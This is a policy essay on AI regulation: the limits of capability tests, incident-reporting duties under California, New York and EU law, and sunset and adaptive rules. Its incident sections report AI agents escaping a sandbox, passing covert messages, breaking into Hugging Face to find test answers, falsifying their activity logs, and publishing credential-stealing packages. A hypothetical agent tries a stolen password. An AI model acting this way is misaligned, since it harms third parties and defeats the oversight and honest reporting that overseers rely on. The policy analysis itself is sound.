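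But a finding that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm goes out of date fastest. It stops applying when the next model is more capable, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate. A law could reasonably accept such a finding for a few months, but accepting it for a whole family of models would keep the conclusion in force after the reason for it had gone.

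The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A group merely protecting Anthropic would hardly have written such a critical review. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it could publish its doubts but could not make the company act on them.

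### Is a narrow test better than none?

Testing rules, like licences, do harm mainly by giving false assurance. In a small example from July, AISI staff left a one-sentence precaution out of a test because they assumed that alignment training made an explicit instruction unnecessary. It is less certain that the instruction would have worked, given the 3 samples in 25.

Defenders of testing reply that a narrow test still catches some problems. They can also argue that if AISI had not been running the models in July, the public might have learned about this behaviour from a successful attack. Tests for help with pathogens still measure roughly what they did in 2023, since a person still has to ask the model for that help. And a government that tests for one hazard employs people who can learn to test for another.

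Both sides can be right, depending on who else is checking. Let *a* be the share of dangerous systems that the official test catches, *b* the share that customers' own checks would catch, and *d* the proportion of those checks that customers drop because a system has passed. If the two kinds of check are independent, the official test and the remaining checks together catch

$$a + (1-a)(1-d)\,b,$$

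compared with *b* if there is no official test. The test is an improvement only if

$$a > \frac{bd}{1 - b(1-d)}.$$

Suppose customers' checks would catch half of all dangerous systems. If a pass on the official test leads customers to drop half of their checks, the test has to catch a third of dangerous systems to keep the total caught from falling. If they drop a tenth, it has to catch about 9%.

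Customers do almost no testing of their own for pathogen risks. Hospitals and banks, for example, do not test whether their chatbot could help a terrorist, so almost any official test is better than none. Customers are often well placed to test agents, however, because they know which accounts and tools their agents will have. An official question-and-answer test catches few dangerous agents, so it could do more harm than good if it made customers even modestly less careful.

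That favours keeping the narrow tests but making their limits clear. Evaluators could publish, with each score, the tools, permissions and computing budget they gave the model, and the hazards they did not examine. The American order makes this difficult for tests of hacking ability, because it keeps the benchmarking process classified and provides for sharing assessments only with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not provide for sharing them with a bank or hospital that is deciding how closely to watch its new agent.

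## Incident reporting rules

A model can pass every test before release and still do damage later, so governments also require developers to report serious incidents. A reporting rule must specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom, by when, and what protection the reporter gets. The definition of an incident matters most, because the other parts apply only to events that meet it.

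### Definitions and deadlines

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, after an amendment that, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, brought it into line with California's law. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, define a "critical safety incident" identically. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

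1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
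3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, one for the largest general-purpose models (Article 55) and one for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Article 73). Under both, a "serious incident" is an event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

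| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | EU Article 73 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | National market surveillance authorities |
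| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same | None separate | None separate |

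Most of these definitions assume that a severe harm has already happened and that someone can trace it to a particular model and developer. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This works better for a faulty medical device than for an agent that someone stops before it causes harm, or for a model running on a stranger's computer. Only the fourth American category applies before anybody is hurt, and it depends on a judgement about future risk. If a foreign government stole a leading model's weights, the developer would have no clear duty to tell California until someone was injured as a result.

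The laws give some protection to those who report incidents. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and under the EU Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California also protects employees who blow the whistle, whereas New York requires large developers to file disclosure statements. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's clause on fines mentions only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must report too.

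### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had set up many of the agents in these runs to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how these agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One team in the company noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security staff who repaired it did not realise what the agents had been using it for. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure what the models could do.

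The agents had to solve 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. An unreleased model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, also took part. Some agents refused to join. The agents that continued gained nothing, since most already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted.

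Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not then know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

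OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. It's less clear which US authorities it told, and when. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the breach to federal officials, and the FBI declined to comment.

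### Was the breach reportable?

The dates below count from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

| Rule | Reportable? | Clause | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Doubtful | Deceiving the developer to get around its controls | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | Doubtful, and not yet in force | Same | 23 July, had it been in force |
| EU Article 55, read literally | Probably not | Serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" |
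| EU Code of Practice | Probably yes | Serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| EU Article 73 | No, because these were not high-risk systems | None | None |

Nobody was killed or injured, so only the deception category could apply in the American states. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the event met that category's elements. The agents had used stolen information to complete their developer's test, but it was unclear whether they had hidden this or just tried everything available. KQED reported that California's law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest element to prove was that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

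The case for reporting became stronger when OpenAI's investigation found that some agents had falsified the records of their own activity and the company called the event a "warning shot" in late August. By then the Californian deadline had passed, so a developer had to decide whether the event was reportable before it had the facts that might have made it so. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of a report is to produce those facts. Officials would have learned little even from a qualifying report, since the state laws require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

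The EU learned more, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that this depended partly on chance. His analysis, which the legal research group LawAI published, starts from an oddity in the Act. Its drafters defined a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models and reused the definition without adapting it. In that context "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the breach damaged none. (New York's law counts intangible property.)

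The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same. Neither is binding, so a company that had not signed the Code could argue from the Act's wording that it had nothing to report.

Read literally, the Act also applies only to models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Herbosch notes an argument that a model headed for the market must comply from the start of its development, which would have covered Sol even if OpenAI had launched it later. On either reading, a breach by Internal Model 1 alone would not have triggered the duty, because that model was never meant for sale.

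Two other cases in 2026 show how uncertain the European duty is. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as confirming that the company filed no formal report. OpenAI did file one about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages. The takeover happened in the spring, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not give the filing date. The wiki takeover was arguably harder to fit into the Code's categories than the RubyGems incident, since it caused no measurable damage. OpenAI's choices therefore do not follow an obvious reading of the law. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain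 under human direction*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other firms, while lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

The breach counted as an incident under looser standards. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international register, lists it as an incident because an AI malfunction had led directly to a cyberattack. The register relies on news coverage, so it can only record events that are already public.

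### Two events that nobody may have to report

Suppose a plumbing supplier with 12 employees gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account. The agent can't pay an invoice because the account doesn't have enough money. It finds a customer's banking password in an old email and tries to log in to the customer's account, but the bank's fraud check blocks the attempt.

The supplier has no duty under any of these laws, since it did not develop the model and an invoicing agent is not a high-risk system. The model's developer has none either, because nobody suffered harm and the agent did not deceive the developer. A regulator would gain little from hearing about this one attempt, but it would be important to discover that the same model had tried it at 2,000 small firms in a month. None of those firms could see the pattern, but the developer of a hosted model could, because every request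 passes through its servers. A useful duty would therefore require developers to look for such patterns and report them, and would exempt the plumbing supplier.

A criminal could download an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and use it to break into a hospital's systems and lock its records. Suppose the hospital postpones operations for a week, but nobody dies. No company operates the model, the criminal won't file a report, and the developer has no logs and might never hear of the attack. Even if the damage exceeded $1 billion, the American definition would probably not apply, because for cyberattacks it requires a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person directed it. European law is broader because it also covers incidents that a model led to indirectly, but the developer would still have to learn that its model was involved.

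The hospital will probably report the attack to health or cybersecurity authorities under other laws. Those authorities typically ask what data the hospital lost and how the intruder got in, and the hospital may not know that the intruder used a model. Agencies with no reason to look for evidence of open-weight misuse will therefore hold some of it. For this threat, adding a question about AI to existing breach forms and paying for the forensic work to answer it would probably help more than any new duty on developers.

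### Empty registers and full inboxes

A reporting rule starts to do harm when people take the absence of reports as evidence of safety. Suppose a definition covers one in a hundred of the events that officials would want to know about. The chance that *n* such events produce no reports at all is

$$0.99^n,$$

which is 90% for 10 events and about 61% for 50. The register would most likely be empty in a quiet year and in a bad one. The calculation also assumes that companies detect and report everything that qualifies.

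This could soon matter in California, where the first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report could accurately list no incidents for the year in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta or Chinese developers doesn't show that they had none. A legislator who saw a blank report might conclude that the other companies are safer, when they may only have disclosed less.

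A register can also fill up with reports of events it was not meant to record. New York's office must review every report from a developer, and the public can submit reports too. Few real events will meet the definition, so many of the reports may be complaints about bad advice from chatbots. American banks, casinos and other financial businesses face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, and they filed more than four million reports in 2023. A small AI office could not carefully read 1% of that number.

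The rules can discourage developers from looking for problems. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, but only of the assessments they choose to do. LawAI warns, in its recommendations for amending SB 53, that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly. Reporting also depends on developers detecting incidents, as the Hugging Face breach shows. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on the evaluations involved. It later found that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

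SB 53's reporting rule still covers little. It imposes very little burden, and it has not prevented reform, since California's Executive Order N-9-26 has already directed officials to recommend a broader definition. The rule would become harmful if legislators saw several years of blank annual reports and concluded that no further legislation was needed.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

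The FAA responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use it to report things that nearly went wrong. NASA runs the system, so reporters do not have to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences, and its analysts remove names before sharing anything. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. A separate rule requires airlines to notify accident investigators immediately of certain events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt.

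The late-May discovery at OpenAI resembles the United crew's escape. About six weeks before the breach, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant the discovery was. A confidential channel open to individual employees might have got the warning to someone who understood it, but only if the office receiving it had such people on staff.

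The aviation model would need changes to work for AI. Removing names protects a pilot because hundreds of thousands of people might have written the report. Only a few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous summary described. Agents also break small rules far more often than airliners come close to hitting mountains, so a system that accepted every case would receive more reports than it could review.

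Herbosch suggests protecting companies that report incidents, as aviation protects its reporters. In a milder version of his proposal, the AI Office would treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith, and would mainly monitor them instead of punishing them. Full immunity would be a mistake for an event like the Hugging Face breach, because a company that had neglected its monitoring could avoid any penalty by reporting the breach. Aviation's protection excludes accidents, and this is a sensible model for AI because it would protect reports of near misses and leave actual harm to the ordinary law.

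### The case for narrow definitions

California's legislators deliberately chose a narrow law. Governor Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its successor as taking "a very light-touch approach". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that the aim was a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

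There are also principled reasons to limit reporting duties. A company facing a $1 million fine needs to know what the law requires. Death and injury are usually easy to establish, but "misaligned behaviour" is not, and a vague duty would lead cautious companies to report everything and bold ones nothing. A small office can properly investigate five serious events but not five thousand minor ones. Short deadlines also take engineers away from stopping an ongoing attack.

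These are good arguments against vague definitions and heavy paperwork, but not for requiring reports only after an injury. SB 53's deception category is both narrow and vague, which is why lawyers could not agree on whether it covered the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena would require a short notice for a wide range of events and a full report only for the most serious. For urgent cases, they suggest a simple notice first and the details once the developer has the problem under control.

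LawAI's amendments would require frontier developers to report four observable events, whether or not harm follows: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and damage to critical infrastructure. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, including those below the compute threshold. The amendments would also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and would let the Office of Emergency Services alert other developers to a shared vulnerability.

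The second of those events needs a narrower definition. An agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone has got around a control, and a large developer might see that thousands of times a day. Lawmakers could limit it to cases where an agent reaches a network its developer had closed to it or uses credentials nobody gave it. A developer can check its logs for both without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and the first would have covered what OpenAI's team saw in May.

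No list written in 2026 will anticipate every kind of incident, so LawAI proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation. SB 53 currently leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature. New York's act already lets its office write rules and ask for more information after an incident, but does not clearly let it change what counts as an incident.

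## Sunset clauses, reviews and rules built to change

Lawmakers who expect a rule to go out of date can include a way to change it. Examples are an expiry date and LawAI's plan to let Californian officials add new kinds of incident. To work, any such method has to overcome whatever keeps old rules in place.

### Why old rules stay in force

Repealing a federal statute in the United States requires both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature, so opponents can block repeal with the support of any one of the three. According to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), Elbridge Gerry made this argument in the First Congress, during a debate on whether an import tax should have an end date.

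Rules also gain supporters after they pass. Suppose a company spends $5 million setting up a compliance department and $1 million a year running it. Repeal would save the company $1 million a year, but it would also spare future competitors the $5 million setup cost. The company might reasonably prefer to keep the rule. The officials who enforce it also have a reason to keep it, since their jobs and expertise depend on it.

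In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked at why American agencies rarely revisit their rules. Some officials told them that their budgets barely covered writing new ones. An agency that reverses itself may also look weak, and companies may be slow to obey a rule they expect to soften. Outside groups didn't press for reviews either, which is more surprising because industry and its critics both challenge new rules in court. McCray and colleagues guess that firms prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing, and that public-interest groups expect to be at a disadvantage when an old fight reopens.

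Presidential orders to re-examine old rules have not helped much. Several presidents since Jimmy Carter have issued them, but only the 1992 effort under George H. W. Bush left a public record of what agencies did. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who advised on that effort, later wrote that it was hard to identify specific changes that resulted.

### The EU AI Act, patched and postponed

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants would be high-risk and a spam filter would not. This assumed that harm comes from a product doing its intended job badly or unfairly. In November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the draft, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which has no single intended purpose. The negotiators kept the list of uses and added a chapter for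 general-purpose models, with training compute as a trigger. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The new chapter was soon out of date. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, six weeks after the act entered into force and almost 11 months before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The negotiators had updated the threat model from 2021 to 2023, but developers had moved on before any company had to comply.

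In the older part of the act, most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

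Companies will therefore not have to meet these duties until more than six and a half years after the Commission drafted them. The delay saves them money, but the rules are still based on the idea that a system's intended use determines how risky it is. The delay also rewarded firms that had waited, because those that had spent money to be ready by August gained no advantage over them, and this gives every firm a reason to wait next time.

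### Rules that end unless somebody renews them

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Gersen's central point is that this changes only the default, but the default matters a great deal because passing any law is so hard. With a sunset, a rule's supporters have to assemble a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents having to assemble one to repeal it.

Sunset clauses are an old device. The American constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended this in the *Federalist Papers* as a way to make Congress publicly reconsider whether it needed an army. Gersen argues that lawmakers know least about a new risk when they first legislate, and that an expiry date makes them decide again once they know more. Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognised risks, which seem to include AI.

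Texas runs one of the best-known modern sunset processes, which applies to agencies. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the steps. The agency first evaluates itself. The staff of a sunset commission then analyse its performance, costs and necessity, and the commission holds public hearings and sends recommendations to the legislature. If lawmakers do nothing, the agency closes. The commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025.

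Most Australian federal regulations lapse on the first 1 April or 1 October after their tenth anniversary, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025). Before then, the responsible department reviews each one and decides whether to remake it.

An expiry date does less to remove bad rules than it seems to, because lawmakers compare the old rule with having no rule at all. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models this and concludes that renewal depends on the permanent policy to which the law would revert, and on whether a few key legislators could accept it. In a simplified version, suppose the deciding legislator wants a rule of strictness *i* on a scale where no rule counts as 0, and the expiring rule has strictness *r*. She votes to renew if the old rule is closer to her ideal than nothing is:

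$$|r - i| < i, \quad \text{which means} \quad 0 < r < 2i.$$

If the alternative is no AI law, a legislator whose ideal strictness is 6 will renew a rule of strictness 11. She may also vote to keep a compute threshold that she thinks misses most of the danger. The sunset improves the rule only if she can hold out for an amendment, which requires someone to have drafted a better version in time.

### What happened where legislatures tried them

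About half the American states passed sunset laws for their agencies after 1976. Gersen reports that they soon fell out of favour because reviews were expensive and had few clear benefits. He quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote that only trivial regulations had disappeared and that legislators would probably have repealed those anyway.

A recent study, *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), is far more positive. It uses data on American states from 1963 to 2022. States adopted sunset laws in different years, which allowed a comparison of the change in an adopting state's economy with the change in other states over the same period (difference-in-differences). The study also compares each adopter with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before it adopted (synthetic controls). According to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic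 Effects of Sunset Laws*, output per person was about 27%, or roughly $9,000, higher within ten years of adoption.

A 27% gain over ten years is hard to believe. It means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would more than double the usual American rate of about 2%. Reviewing state agencies seems very unlikely to do that. According to the study's summary, the effect is meaningfully smaller without badly matched states, some groups of states show negative effects, and gains taper off after about five years. Only four states had adopted sunsets for rules, as opposed to agencies, and the evidence on those is thinner. The study also measures output, so it can't show whether the states removed their outdated rules. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group.

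Australia's figures are more direct. By May 2017 the government had listed 2,024 regulations as approaching their end date, and Ramesh (2018), in *Legislation Amendment (Sunsetting Review and Other Measures) Bill 2018*, reports that 1,215 of them, or 60%, had lapsed, been repealed or been replaced. This is decent evidence that the system clears out some rules. The figures don't show how many came back in nearly the same form, or how many the government would have dropped without a deadline.

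Governments can also exempt important rules from sunsetting. *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?* describes how the government exempted its entire Migration Regulations in 2016, before an official review of the sunset system had finished. The regulations would otherwise have lapsed in October 2018. The minister said that remaking them would be costly and that officials already kept them up to date by amending them several times a year. The paper points out that if they were already up to date, remaking them should not have taken much work. Governments would make the same case for exempting complex AI rules.

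Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in Israel's first parliament to 15.41% in its nineteenth, and most of those in the study expired. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, takes the expirations as a sign that expiry dates can end policies, but his findings also challenge the idea that legislators use them to experiment and learn. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, also doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information.

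A sunset clause might still be worth having if it helped a good rule pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this by showing 1,639 American adults one of 18 versions of a proposed health law, with or without an expiry date and with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators may bargain differently from the members of the public in this study, but the result is a reason not to count on an expiry date to win votes for an AI law.

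### The act that lapsed while its controls continued

The Export Administration Act of 1979, the legal basis for American controls on dual-use goods, had an expiry date. Congress was supposed to reconsider the controls each time the date approached. Congress let the act lapse in 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001, and the act was in force for only about nine months between August 1994 and August 2018.

Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that presidents kept the export control regulations in force through executive orders and a declared national emergency, which they renewed by notice every year. The Clinton administration used these emergency powers to set its supercomputer limits in 1996 and 1999.

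The expiry date was supposed to put pressure on Congress, but the controls continued anyway, so nobody lost much when talks on a new act failed. Legislators who wanted looser controls and those who wanted tighter ones could each refuse a compromise. A president's yearly notice replaced the vote the sunset was meant to force, so Congress probably scrutinized the controls less than it would have under a permanent law with regular hearings. A sunset works only if the power ends, so lawmakers also have to look for other laws that officials could use to keep the rule in force.

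Congress finally passed a replacement in 2018 with no expiry date, which ended the lapses but created another problem. Adler and Walker (2020) argue that agencies can later use power granted by Congress in ways that the legislators who granted it never anticipated. The letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 fits this description, since probably no one voting in 2018 had a chatbot's foreign users in mind.

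### Planned adaptation

Adaptive regulation means rules designed from the start to be revised on evidence, by a stated procedure. McCray and colleagues studied a demanding form of it, planned adaptation, in which an agency commits in advance to reviewing a policy afresh and takes steps to produce new evidence for the review. They found that only five of 32 reported efforts to revise American rules qualified. Six of the rest were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any agency had carried out these reviews.

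They excluded some programmes that changed rules without gathering evidence, and others that gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for instance, produced a series of reports on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used a report to adjust a rule.

The system for air pollution is the most developed of the five. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. The agency's researchers summarise the science, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and then the agency's head decides whether to change the limit. These reviews have changed what the agency measures as well as the limits themselves. Early limits on soot covered all airborne particles. After research showed that small particles did the most harm, the agency switched to measuring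 only those under 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. The equivalent for AI would be replacing training compute with a better measure of danger, which officials find much harder than changing a compute threshold.

To produce this evidence, Congress gave the agency more money for research on particles than it had requested, and scientists planned a ten-year programme around the questions the next reviews would have to answer. McCray and colleagues observe that once officials treat a rule as permanent, nobody has much reason to fund research into whether it works.

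Aviation separates the same two jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and decides what caused them, but it can't change the rules, which is the FAA's job. The board became fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics charged that officials had resisted its recommendations. Authorities have since adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

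The EU already has part of this for AI. Its scientific panel can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, and the Commission decides what to do. The American cyber benchmark of 2026 is less like the aviation system, because the NSA both helps assess models and decides which ones the programme covers.

Drug regulators have considered a more gradual version called adaptive licensing. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes how a regulator approves a drug early for a limited group of patients, follows them through registries and health records, and then revises the licence. An AI developer could do something similar by giving a hosted model to a few monitored users first. This would not work for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

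### Letting officials move the threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to change the compute threshold when technical progress, such as more efficient algorithms or hardware, makes this necessary. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It must first consult experts from the member states, and then Parliament and the Council of national ministers have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. The Commission's power lasts five years and, unlike a power with an ordinary sunset clause, renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

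This is a sensible design, and the Commission can also designate a single dangerous model that falls below the threshold. But the act sets no date by which the Commission must reconsider the threshold. The EPA had a five-year deadline and still began several of its reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. The Commission's duty to act "when necessary" is much harder to enforce than a deadline.

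California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider, among other things, international standards, advice from academics and industry, and whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply. A new California law normally takes effect the following January, so the first recommendations could change the definitions in January 2028 at the earliest, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat the matter as urgent. If legislators ignore the recommendations, the reviews will resemble the highway agency's programme, from which the agency learned things without changing its rules.

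The Bureau of Industry and Security works in the opposite order. The export statute permits it to issue an interim final rule, which it puts into force before taking comments. Its officials decide using intelligence, licence records and information from companies. The bureau took about a year to respond to the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 controls. The weakness of this approach is that outside evidence arrives after the decision and comes mostly from the companies affected. Comments on the AI Diffusion Rule were due on the day companies had to start complying, but the bureau abandoned the rule two days earlier.

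### How far AI moves while officials decide

The table gives a rough measure of these delays, using the earlier estimates of algorithmic efficiency, in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year (*The Price of Progress*) or tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess). The eight months for the Commission is an assumption that allows for consultation, drafting and the three-month wait.

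| Procedure | Time taken | Fall in the compute needed meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission changes the threshold under Article 51(3) | 8 months | 2 to 5 times |
| Export bureau revises its 2022 chip rule | 12 months | 3 to 10 times |
| California recommends, then legislates | 12 to 24 months | 3 to 100 times |
| EU passes the AI Act, from draft to entry into force | 39 months | 37 to 1,900 times |
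| EPA reviews a pollution limit on schedule | 5 years | 240 to 100,000 times |

Nobody knows whether these rates will last, so the lower rows are not forecasts. But even the quickest procedure in the table is slow compared with the market. Moonshot published a model that matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, less than the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object.

Good evidence about AI takes roughly three months to gather when evaluators have access, while acting on it takes eight months to two years. METR spent 11 weeks on its review of AI research at Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute published its detailed study of the July attack in October. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviewing AI rules every three or six months and tightening controls automatically if a specified capability or pattern of incidents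 appears. Xavier has not tested the proposal. The automatic tightening deserves the most attention because it would have the political argument take place before the evidence comes in. It would also require officials to choose the right triggers in advance, and a wrong trigger would take effect automatically too.

Mengesha warns that even good indicators need steady funding and skilled staff. Without them, a monitoring system declines into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

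### The price of changeable rules

Companies find it harder to plan when a rule might vanish or tighten next year. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues that sunset clauses and experimental regulation need not conflict with legal certainty. That seems right when everyone has known the date for years. Permanent laws can be unpredictable too. The Omnibus changed a supposedly settled deadline six days before it arrived.

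Expiry dates also bring lobbyists back. Gersen points out that a temporary favour is worth less than a permanent one. If a rule gives a company an advantage worth *v* each year and the company values next year's gains at a fraction *δ* of this year's, a rule that lasts *n* years is worth

$$v\,\frac{1 - \delta^n}{1 - \delta}, \quad \text{compared with} \quad \frac{v}{1-\delta}$$

for a permanent one. With *δ* at 0.9, a five-year rule is worth 41% as much, so the company should spend less to get it. But it will have to lobby again in year five, and so will everyone else. Leading AI companies can afford to turn up every time, while a small charity may manage it once.

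Legislators can also use an expiry date to hide a law's full cost. Underhill and Ayres describe the 2017 American tax cuts, which Congress projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years. Without the expiry dates on many of the cuts, the projection was $2.2 trillion. Critics predicted that lawmakers would extend the cuts before they ran out, and in 2025 Congress made most of them permanent.

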